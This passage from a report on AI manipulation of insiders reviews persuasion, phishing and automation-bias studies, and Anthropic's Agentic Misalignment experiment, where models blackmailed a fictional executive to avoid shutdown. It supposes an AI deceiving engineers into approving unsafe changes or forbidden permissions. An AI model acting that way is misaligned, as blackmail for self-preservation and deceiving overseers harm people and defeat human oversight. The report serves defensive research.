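In that study, tailoring arguments to the individual had much less effect than choosing a good persuasive method. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Salvi and colleagues, found a larger benefit from tailoring in debates among 900 people. When GPT-4 had details such as its opponent's age, education and political leaning, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of debates that had a clear winner. The evidence on tailored arguments is mixed, but the gap in the phishing trial was very large.

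One explanation is that phishers and political persuaders use personal information differently. A phisher uses it to make a false request look like one the target was expecting. A political persuader uses it to choose between arguments, but a good argument may work on many kinds of people, so tailoring may add little. If so, an AI that studied an insider closely would gain more by disguising its request than by trying to change the insider's mind.

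### Doctors who received wrong advice

Trials in medicine more closely resemble the situation of an engineer who works with an AI system every day. They test trained professionals on decisions in their own field, and the false information comes from a tool the professionals have reason to trust.

Qazi and colleagues ran one such trial in Pakistan in 2025, published as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each worked through six written cases with recommendations from a language model. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received only correct advice.

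The difference probably overstates the harm from bad advice, because the comparison group got good advice. A doctor who ignored the AI might also have scored below 84.9%. Still, even after 20 hours of training, these doctors missed some of the errors.

Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) by also measuring how well clinicians did without advice. The 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed 73% of cases correctly on their own. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model, their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. Showing them an explanation of each prediction did not reliably protect them, even when the explanation pointed to irrelevant parts of an X-ray.

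Experience offers some protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The table shows how often they gave the correct rating.

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
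| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still wrong more than half the time. The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

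This is the best evidence here on expertise. It fits the earlier finding that experts can resist deception when it contains a flaw they know how to spot, but it also shows the limits of that protection. Many specialists accepted a wrong answer even though the researchers only displayed it, without building a relationship with the radiologists or arguing with them when they disagreed.

A misaligned AI might exploit this by telling an engineer that a dangerous change is safe. An engineer who wanted to do the job well, as these doctors did, could be misled without feeling any affection for the AI system or anger at the company. But a diagnosis in a trial is uncertain, so deferring to another opinion is often sensible. An engineer who can run a test or must follow a fixed rule about permissions has less reason to defer.

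### Blackmail without a victim

Some of the best-known results on AI manipulation involved no human target. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave 16 language models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model could then threaten to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

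Anthropic's 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment" tested whether AI models would blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, and knew of no such behaviour in real use.

These percentages give the share of trials in which a model tried blackmail, though they are sometimes mistaken for success rates. Nobody played the executive, so the study provides no evidence of how a real one would most likely respond. He might cancel the shutdown, confess to his wife or show the email to the security team. If he reported the threat, the company would have a strong reason to shut the system down sooner.

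Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive much more often when its written reasoning treated the situation as real (55%) than when it treated it as a test (6.5%), so we shouldn't assume that models misbehave only because they think nothing is at stake. Mythos 5, by contrast, often justified its attacks by calling the people simulated. We can't tell from either result how real people would respond.

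The espionage cases described earlier are a better source on that point, though a limited one. An executive could delay a shutdown by giving in just once.

### From changing an opinion to breaking a rule

The experiments with the most participants measure changes in opinion and donations, which insiders seldom need to guard against. People can change their minds about a tax or donate their own money without doing anything wrong, but an insider who knowingly relaxes a security check has to overcome a sense of duty, the fear of being caught, and perhaps loyalty to colleagues.

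Average changes in opinion are also hard to convert into the probability that one person acts. If an AI system moves people by an average of ten points on a 100-point scale, everybody might have moved ten points, or one person in ten might have moved from one end to the other. In the first case, an engineer who firmly opposed breaking the rule would still oppose it.

Relative success has a similar problem, because its importance depends on how often humans succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skilled human could talk one insider in 1,000 into breaking a serious rule. An AI system that was three times as effective would persuade only three in 1,000. If the human could persuade one in five, the AI system would persuade three in five. Nobody knows which starting point is closer to the truth, since the espionage record does not show how many people refused.

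*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib et al., 2024) tested whether AI advice can lead people to behave dishonestly. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the result, with higher reports earning more money. Some first read advice that encouraged lying, written either by people or by a language model. Both kinds increased dishonest reports by about the same amount, and telling participants that the advice came from an AI made no difference. Advice that encouraged honesty did not make people more honest.

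This is closer to an insider's choice because the participants knew they were lying. But the lie earned them money, hurt nobody they could see and was impossible to prove. An engineer asked to disable a monitor would probably gain nothing and would leave a record. The result shows that an AI system can weaken people's reluctance to cheat when cheating is easy and profitable, but sabotage at work would be very different from that kind of cheating.

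The medical trials have the opposite limitation. Their participants had expertise and professional duties, but believed they were doing what those duties required. The evidence from phishing and wrong advice is therefore fairly relevant to insiders who don't realise they are helping, and it is not reassuring. There is almost no experimental evidence on whether AI can persuade insiders to break a rule knowingly.

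An AI developer could test, without harming its staff, how often engineers grant an AI system permissions that a written rule plainly forbids. The system would request these permissions in a practice environment, sometimes with a persuasive argument, and the developer would count how many engineers approve, refuse or report the request. The engineers would have to know that such exercises take place, which would make them more careful than usual. A high approval rate would therefore be alarming, but a low one would not show how they behave on an ordinary day.
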